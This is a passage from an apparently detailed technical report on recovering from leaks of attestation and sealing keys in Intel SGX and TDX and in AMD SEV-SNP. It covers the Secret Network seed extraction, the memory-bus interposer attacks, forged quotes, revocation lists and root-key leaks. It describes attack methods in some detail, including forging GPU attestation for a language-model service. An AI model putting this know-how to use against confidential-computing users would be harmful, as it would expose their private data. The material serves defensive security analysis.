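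Intel's recovery had limited the stolen key to producing quotes that counted as out of date. CyberLink got that warning with the forged quote and accepted the quote anyway. It made no difference how many customers had patched their PCs, because an attacker needs only one unpatched machine and can choose which one to buy. Rejecting out-of-date machines would have lost CyberLink sales, while the cost of accepting them fell largely on the film studios.

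The researchers advised CyberLink to divide its customers into small groups, with different keys for each. AACS 2.1, a later version of the scheme, includes traitor tracing, a way to work out from a pirated copy whose keys decrypted the film. CyberLink could then revoke that group's keys so that they would not open discs released afterwards. The thief could still decrypt discs already on sale, and a thief who never shared a copy would probably go unnoticed. The researchers also suggested that Intel let operating systems raise the attested version on EPID machines, as EUPDATESVN does on newer ones, so that customers would not need BIOS updates.

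Intel had meanwhile dropped SGX from its 11th-generation Core processors, and it confirms that PCs with these or newer Core chips cannot play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs. CyberLink eventually ended its support too, in a release of 25 January 2024, according to forum user whatever_gong82 in *If you own PowerDVD 22 Ultra, Cyberlink has removed 4K UHD Blu-ray*. CyberLink's support page *Why can’t I play Ultra HD Blu-ray movies on my new Intel* suggests that owners of compatible PCs keep their 7th- to 10th-generation processors and, before updating Windows or Intel's drivers, check that the new version still supports SGX. Customers who want to keep watching their discs therefore have a reason to put off updates.

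### One seed for the whole network

The Secret Network is a blockchain, a shared ledger maintained by many independently run computers called nodes. Most blockchains let anyone read every transaction, but the Secret Network processes encrypted transactions inside SGX enclaves. It introduced this feature in September 2020, and by early October 2022 its currency was worth about $150 million in total.

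Every node has to process the same transactions, so every node's enclave held a copy of the same 32-byte secret, the consensus seed. From it the enclaves derived one key for reading users' messages and another for encrypting stored data such as account balances. The network had never changed the seed. A new node received it as follows:

1. The node's enclave made a key pair. The node then published the public key on the blockchain, with a signed report from Intel's attestation service.
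2. Existing nodes checked the report, the enclave's measurement and whether the machine was safe from known flaws.
3. They encrypted the seed to the new node's public key and published the result.
4. The new enclave decrypted the seed and sealed it on the node's own disk. From then on, the node could restart or update without attesting again.

A node had to deposit about $35,100 to propose new entries for the ledger, but one that only followed the ledger and answered queries just needed a machine that passed attestation. *SGX.Fail*, the slides of a talk by Genkin and Garman on this research, puts the price of joining at under one dollar.

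People in the network believed that ÆPIC Leak did not affect them, because the documentation required server hardware and the researchers who discovered the flaw had not attacked any server chips. But Rocket Lake server chips share their design with desktop processors that have the flaw. The network also accepted machines that were not servers, despite the documentation.

Van Schaik and colleagues bought a Hewlett Packard Enterprise server with a Rocket Lake Xeon and registered it as a node. Intel had not yet carried out its TCB recovery, so the machine passed attestation and the network sent it the seed. The researchers used ÆPIC Leak on their own server while its enclave was opening the sealed file. The attack gave them part of the key material, enough to calculate the rest.

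Anyone with the seed could decrypt every transaction since the feature began and the stored data of all contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer assets on the network. An attacker could have reconstructed everyone's balances and payment histories. To protect users, the researchers decrypted only their own transfer and a picture they had hidden in a digital token. An attacker could not have used the seed to steal ordinary funds, because the part of the network that agrees on the ledger doesn't use enclaves. Tokens that contain a secret, such as a login key, were at risk of theft.

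### Register first, extract later

To get the seed, an attacker had to register a vulnerable machine before the network stopped accepting it, which took no expertise beyond following the public instructions. The attacker could then break the seal on the file months or years later, without contacting anyone. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes the most critical period as running from 9 August 2022, when the flaw became public, to 4 October, when the network blocked registration.

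A recovery on the day of disclosure would have closed that window. But a recovery can only control which machines receive a secret afterwards, so it would not have cut off nodes that had joined earlier with affected chips. Those nodes already had the seed on disk and did not have to attest again. Researchers had reported ÆPIC Leak to Intel on 5 December 2021, eight months before it became public, and anyone else who found the flaw could have used it throughout that time.

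It is uncertain whether anyone else took the seed. Secret Network's developers reported that about 20 vulnerable machines had joined since the disclosure, including the researchers' own (Secret Network, 2022). They traced nearly all the others to known participants and were confident that no data had leaked. The researchers replied that an attacker could have prepared a sealed copy through an existing node without leaving a registration on the blockchain, and the count would miss this. The developers accepted that this was possible in theory but considered it implausible. The count makes mass theft unlikely but can't rule out a single copy, which would be enough to read everything. Van Schaik and colleagues therefore advised treating all earlier transactions as compromised.

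### What the network did

The developers responded in three steps, each of which left something exposed.

| Step | What it prevented | What stayed exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked all registrations (4 October 2022) | New machines getting the seed | Sealed copies on machines that had already joined |
| Excluded vulnerable chip groups and expelled their nodes (2 November 2022) | Unpatched machines rejoining | Any copy that an operator had made beforehand |
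| Moved to a new seed (version 1.7.1 of the software) | Reading new data with the old seed | Everything from before the change |

For the first step, the developers cancelled their own access key to Intel's attestation service, so nobody could get the report needed to register. This kept out safe machines along with vulnerable ones. To readmit the safe ones, they used the group number in each EPID quote, which reflects the processor type and patch level. Intel does not publish what the numbers mean, so the developers needed help from Intel and the researchers to decide which groups to block.

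The software also deleted the secrets on the nodes it expelled, but an operator could have copied the sealed file to another disk first.

The third step was harder because the original design had no easy way to introduce a new seed. According to Secret Network's *Consensus seed rotation*, existing nodes proved with a fresh quote that they could still attest, then got the new seed from a server that the developers ran. The change did not re-encrypt older data, so new nodes receive both seeds and use the old one for anything from before the change.

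Anyone with the old seed could still read past transactions, because the encrypted transactions are on a public ledger and anyone may already have copied them. The developers were working on a way to re-encrypt the network's stored data, but that could not change copies outside the network. As long as new nodes receive the old seed, a later break of SGX on any one of them could expose the early transactions again.

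### When a service can afford to be strict

In August 2023 the network faced the same decision over Downfall. It stopped registrations while the developers assessed the flaw. Secret Network (2023) then proposed an emergency upgrade that admitted only patched machines and gave existing nodes until 21 August to patch or move to other hardware. Participants approved it within a day, with 99.97% of the vote. The deadline was four weeks before 19 September, when Intel planned to start enforcing the fix.

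CyberLink could hardly have given home users a week to install new BIOS software. The Secret Network's operators had chosen to run nodes and had reason to follow announcements, and the network could continue without a few of them because the others held the same data. If CyberLink refused a customer's only PC, the customer could not watch the film. A service can refuse unpatched machines more easily when it has patched ones to spare. In the hospital example, this would be a reason to rent servers from two companies, so that a slow update at one does not stop the work.

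DCAP lets relying parties set their own deadlines, but they still have to decide who bears the risk until then. A service can easily choose a lenient deadline if the secrets it guards belong to someone else.

As a compromise, van Schaik and colleagues suggest that while a flaw is unfixed, services admit new machines only by invitation or only from unaffected processor groups. They also recommend deciding this in advance. The Secret Network, for example, could have its software stop registrations automatically whenever someone discloses a serious flaw. A false alarm would then delay new members, but existing ones could continue as normal.

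### What new keys do not restore

New chip keys did not make the exposed disc keys or consensus seed secret again. Each service had to replace its own secrets, which may be difficult or impossible. CyberLink could issue new keys for future films but could not alter discs in people's homes. Van Schaik and colleagues recommend using several separate keys instead of one master key, so that a leak exposes less and less has to be replaced.

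Data that an enclave sealed before the update may remain secret afterwards, but the old sealing keys can still decrypt it. After Foreshadow, Anjuna recommended resealing and re-signing stored data with new keys. That does not protect old backups, and the data's owner may not know how many the operator has kept. The only complete remedy is to make the old contents worthless, for instance by changing any password or key they include.

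Old quotes lose their value as evidence when a flaw exposes attestation keys. Suppose the hospital has kept a quote from last spring to show that an audited enclave produced a set of test results. If Intel then discloses such a flaw, the hospital can no longer tell whether the enclave or a forger signed the quote. A fresh quote from the patched server doesn't help, because it describes only the server's present state. Someone with a stolen key can sign a quote today and present it as last spring's, unless an independent record shows when the hospital received the quote.

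The Secret Network had such records because its blockchain stored a dated attestation report for every node. But a correct date proves little if the signing key might already have leaked by then. Van Schaik and colleagues also extracted the EPID attestation key of their own server. They concluded that an attacker with such a key could probably run an entire node outside SGX, and its registration would look like any other node's.

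Revoking a stolen key helps only relying parties that fetch the new revocation list. In November 2025, after researchers built a bot that signed fake quotes with a genuine key, Intel updated its lists and asked relying parties to refresh their copies. The bot came with a sample checking tool that contained an older list, so the tool would continue to accept the fakes.

Some machines never get the fix because Intel stops servicing old processors. Intel warns that it may not list these processors in its table of recoveries or evaluate whether new flaws affect them. A relying party therefore can't conclude that an old chip is safe just because Intel reports no problem with it. An UpToDate status may cover only the flaws that Intel evaluated earlier.

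The owner of such a machine may have installed every available update. Secret Network's 2025 notice *Upcoming Network Upgrades* gave operators about 60 days to replace nodes that ran on Xeon E-2200 or older processors. Version 1.24.1 of the software then blocked those nodes by processor type, according to Secret Network's *Mainnet Upgrade to 1.24.1*. Excluding these machines is the safe choice for the network, but the operators had to pay for new hardware.

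### Intel's part in every recovery

The Secret Network's developers depended on Intel. They blocked registrations through Intel's attestation service and needed Intel to identify the vulnerable groups. Intel's reference data had also let the vulnerable server join. Secret Network later told its users that it had to rebuild its registration process for DCAP because Intel was retiring EPID. PowerDVD lost its main use for SGX when Intel removed the feature from new Core chips, and CyberLink, which makes PowerDVD, had no control over that decision.

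Other services were in the same position. Before the Downfall recovery, amela (2023) told operators on the Oasis network in *Important SGX update* that Intel "will force" a recovery on 19 September. amela added that they would need BIOS updates from their hardware suppliers to keep passing attestation.

TCB recovery depends most basically on Intel, which controls the microcode. The one-way key chain stops old microcode from computing new keys, but it does not protect against bad new microcode. If Intel signed an update with a deliberate weakness and a higher version number, chips running it would derive the newest keys, and relying parties would see them as up to date. Someone who stole Intel's signing key could do the same. There is no evidence in the record that either has happened.

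Intel could also imitate any genuine machine, because it holds a copy of every chip's root provisioning key. A government might compel it to do so.

*An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX* assumes that the hardware has no back doors and that Intel behaves honestly during attestation. Researchers at Cybernetica, an Estonian company that develops privacy technology, wrote the paper. They describe the inside of Intel's chips as almost completely opaque, so outsiders have to infer how the chips work from documentation and patents. Even with full access, they argue, proving that such a complex processor is secure would be an enormous task.

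Intel also decides what counts as up to date and when a new requirement takes effect. A relying party can apply a stricter rule than Intel's, but its information about patch levels still comes from Intel. Intel can make mistakes in this data, as it did in recovery 19. Because Intel signs each file, relying parties could archive every version and detect whether Intel gave different customers different data. However, they could not independently check whether a correctly signed file was accurate.

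### Ways to depend on Intel less

Jackson (2017), in *Trust is in the Keys of the Beholder*, looked for ways to free sealing and attestation from Intel's control. A user who trusts one of the two functions can use it to build an independent version of the other. For instance, the hospital could check an enclave once through Intel's attestation service, then give it the hospital's signing key. The enclave would seal this key and sign later messages with it, and the hospital could recognise those messages even if that service closed.

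This would make the hospital less dependent on Intel's service but not on Intel's chip. The new key would be in the same enclave memory that Foreshadow could read. It would also be outside Intel's version scheme, so a microcode update would not replace it. After each break, the hospital would have to do its own recovery, and it would probably need Intel's attestation again to learn which servers had the fix. Jackson also outlined a hypothetical approach that tests an enclave with software instead of using the secrets Intel puts in the chip, but the enclave would still run on Intel's processor.

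Services can also add checks that do not come from Intel. In 2025, after researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could forge its quotes, Secret Network suspended new registrations, restricted membership to a list of known nodes and changed the seed again. After that, a stolen attestation key was not enough to join. The developers planned to let members vote on new machines, but to admit servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud without a vote because Microsoft can certify that a machine is in one of its data centres.

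These checks replace some of the trust in Intel with trust in other organisations. The network's members now rely on whoever approves the list, and a blockchain that anyone could once join is now harder to join. A cloud company's certificate shows where a server is, but not whether its microcode is current. The researchers noted in 2022 that the cloud company's administrators might also be able to attack the server. To avoid relying on a single company, Secret Network and several similar projects set up a consortium called Proof of Cloud, whose members check where each other's servers are. They still use Intel's attestation to check what the servers are running.

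A service can limit the damage from an SGX break by relying on SGX for less. Van Schaik and colleagues recommend treating it as one of several defenses. In its 2022 account, the Secret Network proposed companion networks that would use fully homomorphic encryption. Data processed that way would stay secret even if an attestation key were stolen or the chip maker were dishonest. But blockchain designers originally chose enclaves because of the overhead of cryptographic alternatives.

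## Which breaks can a higher version number not repair?

A TCB recovery works when new microcode closes a leak before the chip derives its new keys. In 2025 two research teams published three attacks on a leak that microcode cannot close. The teams put a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a server's memory module and its slot to watch or redirect traffic to and from the processor. A higher version number can also fail if a stolen key goes unnoticed, the root key in the fuses leaks, or the microcode computes the keys wrongly.

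### Watching the memory bus

SGX encrypts enclave data before it leaves the processor package, so someone who taps the memory bus sees only ciphertext. On current servers, though, the same 16 bytes written to the same address under the same key always produce the same ciphertext. Intel (2025) explains that an observer who sees enough traffic can compile a dictionary of which ciphertext stands for which value.

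An attacker can use such a dictionary to recover a signing key. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe in *Poster* how they did this in the TEE.fail attack. Software that signs with ECDSA processes a secret number a few bits at a time, fetching an entry from a small table in memory for each group of bits. The researchers identified each entry by its ciphertext, learned the bits from it, and recovered the key from a single signature.

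SGX on older PCs resisted this kind of attack because its encryption varied with every write. Intel dropped this feature on servers so that SGX could protect up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB. The server version also lacks the older design's protection against replay, in which an attacker puts back an earlier copy of the encrypted data.

Battering RAM, from a team that includes KU Leuven, changes memory traffic as well as observing it. Before a server switches on SGX, its firmware checks that no two addresses lead to the same place in memory. The interposer behaves normally during this check. Later, according to The Hacker News (2025), the attacker flips a switch and the interposer silently redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. KU Leuven says the attack gets around the software fixes that Intel and AMD released for BadRAM, the team's earlier attack of this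 type.

| Attack | Intel servers affected | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Third-generation Xeon, DDR4 memory | About $1,000 | An SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM | Third-generation Xeon, DDR4 memory | Under $50 | Access to protected memory, and the ability to corrupt or replay it |
| TEE.fail | Fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | The PCK of machines with the status UpToDate |

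These prices matter because earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000, and some services had dismissed physical attacks as laboratory exercises. Chuang and colleagues built their setup from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The WireTap team extracted its key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

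TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system. The researchers could watch only one memory channel, so they modified the operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel. This requirement offers little protection against a server's operator, who controls the operating system and can open the case.

### The new key leaks too

Suppose the operator of the hospital's server has used an interposer to read the machine's PCK at version 4. Intel releases version 5, and the operator installs it immediately. The server derives a new PCK that nobody could have computed from the old one, and Intel certifies it. When the Provisioning Certification Enclave uses the new PCK to sign a statement, the operator reads the key off the bus in the same way as before.

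The one-way chain still stops an attacker from computing version 5 keys from version 4 keys, but this attacker waits for the chip to compute them. The hospital sees the server's status as UpToDate throughout.

The fault is in the processor's memory encryption engine, which Intel told Chuang and colleagues it cannot update with microcode. A full repair therefore needs new chips. Sakurai judged in *TEE Anchor* (September 2026) that waiting for them was unrealistic.

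Software can make the dictionary less useful. Intel suggests in its technical paper mixing random values into sensitive data and changing them at every write, which takes extra storage. Intel could in principle rewrite the Provisioning Certification Enclave to do this, raise its version number and carry out a normal recovery. That might protect the PCK, but other enclaves would still leak until every enclave developer added the same protection, much as they had to for Load Value Injection. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated such a leak on the Secret Network. They ignored the attestation keys, read a node's private key directly from the network's own enclave, and used it to obtain the master key that all the nodes share.

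A recovery does help against a thief who no longer has the machine. Suppose the previous owner of the hospital's server read its PCK before selling the server. If a later recovery requires new microcode on that type of processor, the stolen key will count as out of date, and the thief cannot read the new key from a distance. But Intel schedules recoveries for other flaws, so the hospital might have to wait a long time for one, plus another year if its software uses standard TCB Info. The hospital also has to refuse machines that are out of date, or the stolen key will still work.

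### Outside the threat model

Intel treats these attacks as out of scope. Its 28 October announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), says the new research "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement" for physical attacks of this type. The technical paper that followed in November rates the confidentiality of server memory against physical attackers as partial, because the encryption is reliable only against someone who sees each ciphertext once, and lists no protection against replay. AMD took the same position and said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations.

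Chuang and colleagues reply that many services use these chips in ways the makers' threat models do not cover. The makers expect servers to stand in data centres whose operators guard them. Some blockchains admit any machine with a good attestation, wherever it is, because they do not want to trust operators. BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum system, uses Intel's TDX and processes millions of dollars in value each month. The researchers showed that a dishonest operator there could extract configuration secrets and profit by trading ahead of other users without detection.

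Intel had warned customers about physical attacks before 2025, and a service that lets strangers join from home has ignored that warning. But Intel's attestation gives relying parties no way to act on it. A quote shows the processor's type and patch level, but not whether the server is in a guarded data centre or somebody's garage. Because of Intel's decision, there is also no recovery for TEE.fail, so the status of the affected machines does not change.

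The exclusion also affects how to read Intel's claims about its record. *Breaking the Root of Trust* (Bryant, 2026), an Intel article from May, reviews attempts to break confidential computing and other basic guarantees, and states that outsiders have found no such issues on Intel's latest platforms. That claim holds only if physical attacks are excluded, because Intel's own announcement about TEE.fail, which the article does not mention, lists Xeon 6 among the affected processors.

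### A borrowed GPU

TEE.fail also defeated attestation for AI accelerators. NVIDIA's GPUs can attest to their own state through a feature called Confidential Computing. A service that runs an AI model on such a GPU also needs attestation from the server's main processor, which handles the data before and after the GPU does.

Chuang and colleagues forged the main processor's part of the attestation with a stolen Intel key. They could then present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as if the GPU were their own. They tested this on a host for programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, both built with dstack, a software kit from Phala Network. Both applications passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no protection.

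The researchers did not need to extract a key from the GPU. A user of the language model would have seen genuine evidence about a genuine GPU, while the operator could read the conversation on another machine. Patching the GPU or giving it new keys would not have prevented this, because the false attestation came from the processor next to it.

### Who owns the machine?

Since nobody can patch the encryption engine, relying parties have to find out whether an attacker could have had physical access to the server. The Proof of Cloud consortium does this by checking where servers are located. Intel has proposed Platform Ownership Endorsements, in which a server's owner signs a statement that the machine belongs to it. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines the format. The statement names the owner and includes an identifier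 that also appears in the server's attestation. If the two match, the hospital knows which company claims the server.

Sakurai's TEE Anchor works similarly but also covers AMD processors and Arm designs. It ties the owner's certificate to a permanent identifier of the platform. Sakurai considered using the attestation key instead, but that key changes with every TCB update, so the owner would have to issue new certificates after each recovery. In tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds for SGX and TDX.

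Such a certificate protects against an attacker who steals a key from a server at home and pretends to be a cloud company, but not against the cloud company's own technicians. SGX was supposed to let the hospital use a server without trusting its operator, but the hospital now has to trust the operator to keep interposers out. This may be acceptable for a hospital that rents from a large cloud company, but it removes the reason for using SGX in a blockchain open to anyone.

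Endorsements can also become outdated, because Intel's software for creating them sets a default lifetime of five years and a company may sell a server long before that. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter lifetimes and suggest renewing endorsements whenever Intel carries out a TCB recovery. TEE Anchor includes a revocation list, so an owner can withdraw its certificate without waiting for the chip's manufacturer.

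### Cancelling one key

If Intel learns that a particular PCK has leaked, it can revoke the key's certificate. Without revocation, a thief could use the key for a long time, because PCK certificates are valid for about seven years. Intel lists the certificates it has revoked in a signed file called a certificate revocation list, which has a number, an issue date and a date for the next update (Intel, 2018).

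Intel revoked the key that the TEE.fail researchers' bot used to sign fake quotes. On its customer forum, Intel asked relying parties to make sure their copy of the revocation list dated from after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November 2025, 12 days after its announcement about the attack.

A relying party with an older copy of the revocation list would have kept accepting the bot's quotes. Its software checks whether the server's certificate is on the list and continues if it isn't. The old list still has a valid signature, and until the date of the next update, nothing in it suggests that a newer one exists. The quote is also valid, since it comes from a genuine key with a genuine certificate at a current patch level. Software that never replaces its copy, like the bot's sample tool, can accept a revoked key indefinitely unless it checks that date.

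As with TCB Info, the hospital can reduce this risk by fetching the list directly from Intel, shortly before it releases a secret.

Revocation lists help only after someone notices the theft. TEE.fail announced its theft and provided forged quotes as a demonstration, but a criminal would have no reason to do either. Intel invites anyone who suspects misuse of a key to report it, but a relying party may have little evidence. One platform's certificate appearing in two distant places at once would be suspicious, but an operator who forges quotes only for its own server would leave no such trace. Sakurai notes that revocation through the manufacturer can take time even after someone reports the problem.

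### Can the server be trusted again?

Revoking a stolen key stops both the thief and the honest owner from using it, so the owner needs a new one. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a post on Intel's forum, a customer called Elod asked which recovery procedures Intel supports after such a leak and how long they take. Elod pointed out that someone could attack a processor months or years before its new owner installs it, and use the stolen key later. The question had received no replies when the page was archived in November 2025.

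The SGX factory reset, which fixed the outdated Dell server, should repair most of the damage from a stolen PCK. On Xeon Scalable servers, even those with one processor, it deletes the random platform keys from which the PCK is derived. At the next start, according to Intel, the microcode generates new ones and the server becomes a new "platform instance", which has to register again. The new PCK is mathematically unrelated to the stolen one, and the version number does not need to change.

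Intel presents the reset as a way to recycle servers. To use it after a leak, an owner would have to do the following:

1. Inspect the server, remove any interposer and lock the machine away. Otherwise the attacker can read the new key as well.
2. Copy any data that exist only in sealed form to a safe place, because the reset makes them unreadable.
3. Carry out the reset and register the server again. Each processor signs the registration with a fuse-derived key that only the microcode can compute, so an attacker who read enclave memory probably does not have it.
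4. Ask Intel to revoke the old certificate. The reset changes the keys on the server but has no effect on the thief's copy, which can still sign as the old platform instance.
5. Issue new ownership endorsements, since the old ones name the previous instance.

The second step is risky if the attacker has already forged or replaced sealed files, so the owner may be better off restoring everything from a trusted source. The fourth step depends on Intel, and on relying parties refreshing their lists.

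A reset makes sense even without evidence of theft. The Fedora Project recommends one when a machine that has used SGX gets a new owner, and Sakurai suggests that organisations do one when they install a server. A reset does not cancel a key that the previous owner copied, but a different key will protect the new owner's data.

PCs whose PCK comes directly from the fuses have no equivalent. Their PCK changes only when a version number rises, so after a leak the owner has to wait for Intel's next TCB recovery.

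### If the root key leaks

On 26 August 2024 Mark Ermolov, a researcher at the Russian company Positive Technologies, announced the extraction of both root keys from an Intel processor, a low-cost Celeron from the discontinued Gemini Lake family. heise online reports that Ermolov had physical access to the chip and exploited several flaws for which, according to Intel, patches had existed since 2017.

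Ermolov did not get the keys in usable form. Lauverjat explains in *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* that a microcode flaw exposed the contents of the fuses, but only in encrypted form. The key that decrypts them, called the global wrapping key, is built into the chip's circuits, and Ermolov did not obtain it. Ermolov and Intel agree about this. Lauverjat's company, Mithril Security, had built a product on SGX and had customers to reassure, but the analysis still concludes that the affected chips can never fully recover.

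A higher version number cannot replace the encrypted values stored in a chip's fuses. Intel's patches prevent attackers from reading these values in future, but do not help if an attacker has already copied them. That chip's security then depends only on the wrapping key, which other chips of the same design share. Lauverjat expects that reading this key with laboratory equipment would be far harder than reading fuses, and considers a software flaw that exposes it a more realistic danger.

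If an attacker had both, no version number would help, because the one-way chain starts from the root key. In the earlier example, the thief could compute the version 4 keys as easily as the chip does, and could compute the keys for versions 5 to 8 before Intel had written the microcode for those versions.

The random platform keys on Xeon Scalable servers would not prevent this either, because their storage and registration depend on the fuses. An attacker who knew the root key could decrypt the stored copy, or register a server that does not exist using the processor's identity.

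Intel could then only revoke the chip permanently, and the owner would have to replace it even if they had installed every update on time. If the wrapping key leaked, Intel would also have to consider revoking other chips of the same design, because it could not tell which chips' fuse values someone had already copied. Lauverjat expects Intel would revoke the affected processors, and suggests that cautious services block them in advance. Revoking a family of old Celerons costs little, but revoking a current server processor would be very expensive.

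This kind of loss has since happened to AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted the root seed behind the chips' attestation keys.

### Mistakes in making the keys

The recovery mechanism is microcode, and it can have bugs. Some Xeon D processors, which Intel makes for compact servers, made a calculation error when deriving keys. According to Tenable's *CVE-2023-43490* (2024), this might have let a privileged user on the machine obtain information. The severity score is 5.3 out of 10. The entry gives no details of the error, so it is unclear which keys the error weakened or by how much.

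Intel used TCB recovery to repair this flaw, even though the flaw was in the recovery mechanism itself. This is possible if the root key is still secret and new microcode can do the calculation correctly. The corrected microcode then derives sound keys for the new version, and relying parties can refuse the old one. Data already sealed under the faulty keys remain as poorly protected as before. The correct calculation also produces different keys, so to open old files, a processor would have to keep using the faulty calculation for old versions.

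A flaw in the check that decides which microcode a processor accepts would be worse. Bryant describes such a case at AMD, where several generations of processors authenticated updates with a secret key that was an example from a published standard. Google researchers disclosed in March 2025 that they could use this key to forge microcode. In a scheme like Intel's, such a flaw would do the same damage as the theft of the manufacturer's signing key, because an attacker could give forged microcode the newest version number and obtain that version's keys.

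| Type of break | Remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Software reads enclave data inside the processor, as in Foreshadow | New microcode, a higher version number and new keys | Secrets already taken and old copies of sealed data |
| Someone reads or redirects the memory bus | None for chips already sold; owners can guard their servers and vouch for them | New keys leak like the old ones, and relying parties have to trust the owner |
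| One PCK leaks and the attacker no longer has access | Revocation, plus a factory reset on Xeon Scalable servers | Thefts that nobody notices, and relying parties with old revocation lists |
| A chip's root key leaks in usable form | Permanent revocation and a new processor | All the chip's past attestations are in doubt, and its owner bears the cost |
| The microcode derives keys incorrectly | Corrected microcode and a higher version number, if the root key is safe | Data sealed under the faulty keys |
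| An attacker can forge microcode | A repair to the signature check, if the chip allows one, before new keys | Any key the forged microcode could reach, possibly including the root |

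## Do AI accelerators have anything like this today?

A manufacturer that fixes a flaw in a chip's firmware can show the fix to relying parties in two ways. The chip can get a signing key that it could not have computed before the fix, as Intel's patched processors do, or it can use its old key to sign the new version number. If the flaw exposed the old key, as Foreshadow did, the chip needs a new one.

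NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs appear to get a new signing key when certain parts of their firmware change, but NVIDIA has not published which parts. The scheme most similar to Intel's is in AMD's server processors. These are not AI accelerators, but an NVIDIA GPU can run in confidential mode only with a protected virtual machine on the server's main processor, which may be made by AMD or Intel.

### One key for every version

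AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) protects whole virtual machines from the server's operator, as Intel's TDX does. A small separate core on the chip, the AMD Secure Processor, manages the encryption keys and signs attestation reports. On the first two generations of AMD's EPYC server processors, the Secure Processor signed with a Chip Endorsement Key that stayed the same for the life of the chip. An update changed the version number in the report but not the key that signed it.

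In *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (2019), Buhren, Werling and Seifert ran modified firmware on the secure processors of three AMD EPYC chips and read out the chips' private endorsement keys. AMD's key server supplied genuine certificates for those keys. An attacker with such a key could sign a report with any version number. AMD could fix the firmware, but the fixed chip would still have the stolen key, so relying parties could not tell its reports from forgeries. The researchers planned to publish the exact method only once customers could buy fixed hardware.

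### Three countdowns instead of one

AMD changed the design in its third EPYC generation, Milan, which introduced a version of the feature called SEV-SNP. These chips sign with a Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that two chips with the same firmware have different VCEKs, and that a chip's VCEK changes with its firmware version.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* sets out the derivation on Milan. Three components each have a security version number from 0 to 255: the secure processor's boot loader, its SEV firmware and the microcode of the main cores. The chip works through them in that order. For a component at version v, the calculation is:

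```
next secret = H( zeros, current secret hashed 255 − v times )
```

H is a one-way hash function, and the first secret is a root seed in the chip's fuses. The result for the boot loader becomes the starting secret for the SEV firmware, and so on.

As in Intel's chain, a newer version takes fewer hashes. The chip hashes the root seed 251 times for version 4 of the boot loader and 250 times for version 5. The final hash, with zeros in front, makes the secret for the next component differ from every value in the chain.

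In Intel's patent, only the microcode has a one-way chain, and an access check protects the version numbers of the other components. AMD has a chain for each of three components, so raising any component's version number gives the chip a new key that the old firmware could not compute. As in Intel's design, newer firmware can compute the older keys. AMD uses this to let an updated machine attest at an earlier version.

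AMD issues a certificate for each combination of chip and firmware versions. Relying parties can download these certificates from a public AMD service, according to a wiki page of the IETF, the internet standards body. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) also covers fetching certificates for new versions in advance. To issue those, AMD must be able to calculate a chip's new keys before the chip installs the update, as Intel can.

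The relying party decides which versions to accept. AMD's security bulletins list the firmware packages that contain each fix, and the hospital would use those lists to set its own minimum version.

Some fixes do not show up in the version numbers. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, a bulletin on fixes from late 2025, uses a single bit of platform information to show that a machine has the fix. In the package for Milan, AMD left the boot loader's version number unchanged. If no other number rises either, the chip keeps its VCEK, and a thief who already has that key can sign a report with the bit set. AMD considered this flaw outside its threat model and offered the fix as an extra defence. A relying party that wants to require the fix has to check the bit as well as the versions.

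### When an attacker reaches the root seed

AMD's design depends on the boot ROM, the code that starts the secure processor and can't be changed after manufacture. The ROM checks the boot loader's signature, does the first countdown, and then blocks access to the root seed until the next restart.

*One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren, Jacob and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on the ROM. The researchers manipulated the chip's supply voltage until the ROM made an error and accepted their own firmware, which they had given the highest version number, 255. The chip hashes the root seed zero times for that version, so whoever controls firmware with that number can obtain the seed and derive the key for any version. The attack worked on Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3, all the processor designs that then supported SEV. As proof, the researchers published signatures over the paper's title, which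 anyone could check with public keys from AMD's servers.

This attack requires physical access, which AMD excludes from its threat model. But attackers can steal a key from their own chip and use it against virtual machines on other servers, without physical access to those servers.

In 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* showed that Milan could be attacked without even physical access. The researchers exploited a flaw in how the ROM decrypts firmware, which AMD had disclosed in 2021, to run their own code on the secure processor. They then found that the chip blocks reads of its secret fuses but not writes, and used this gap to recover the root seed.

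According to AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader*, the company had already mitigated the first part of the attack in 2021, and that part no longer works on firmware from MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onwards. On 29 April 2026, AMD told the researchers that the fuse problem needed no action either, because exploiting it depends on the older flaw.

That reply does not settle the matter, because attackers can use old firmware. The ROM has no rollback protection, so the server's operator can write an old version to the board's flash memory, extract the seed and then reinstall the current version. On Milan, a flaw in old firmware therefore endangers the keys of every later version. The hospital could not detect the theft from an attestation report, even one showing the latest version, so it would have to refuse Milan processors or trust the operator.

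### Forged microcode

The versioned key worked better against EntrySign, the flaw that let Google researchers forge microcode for AMD processors. AMD first listed Zen 1 to Zen 4 as affected and later added Zen 5, according to *AMD Zen 5 CPUs also affected by microcode vulnerability* in Tom's Hardware.

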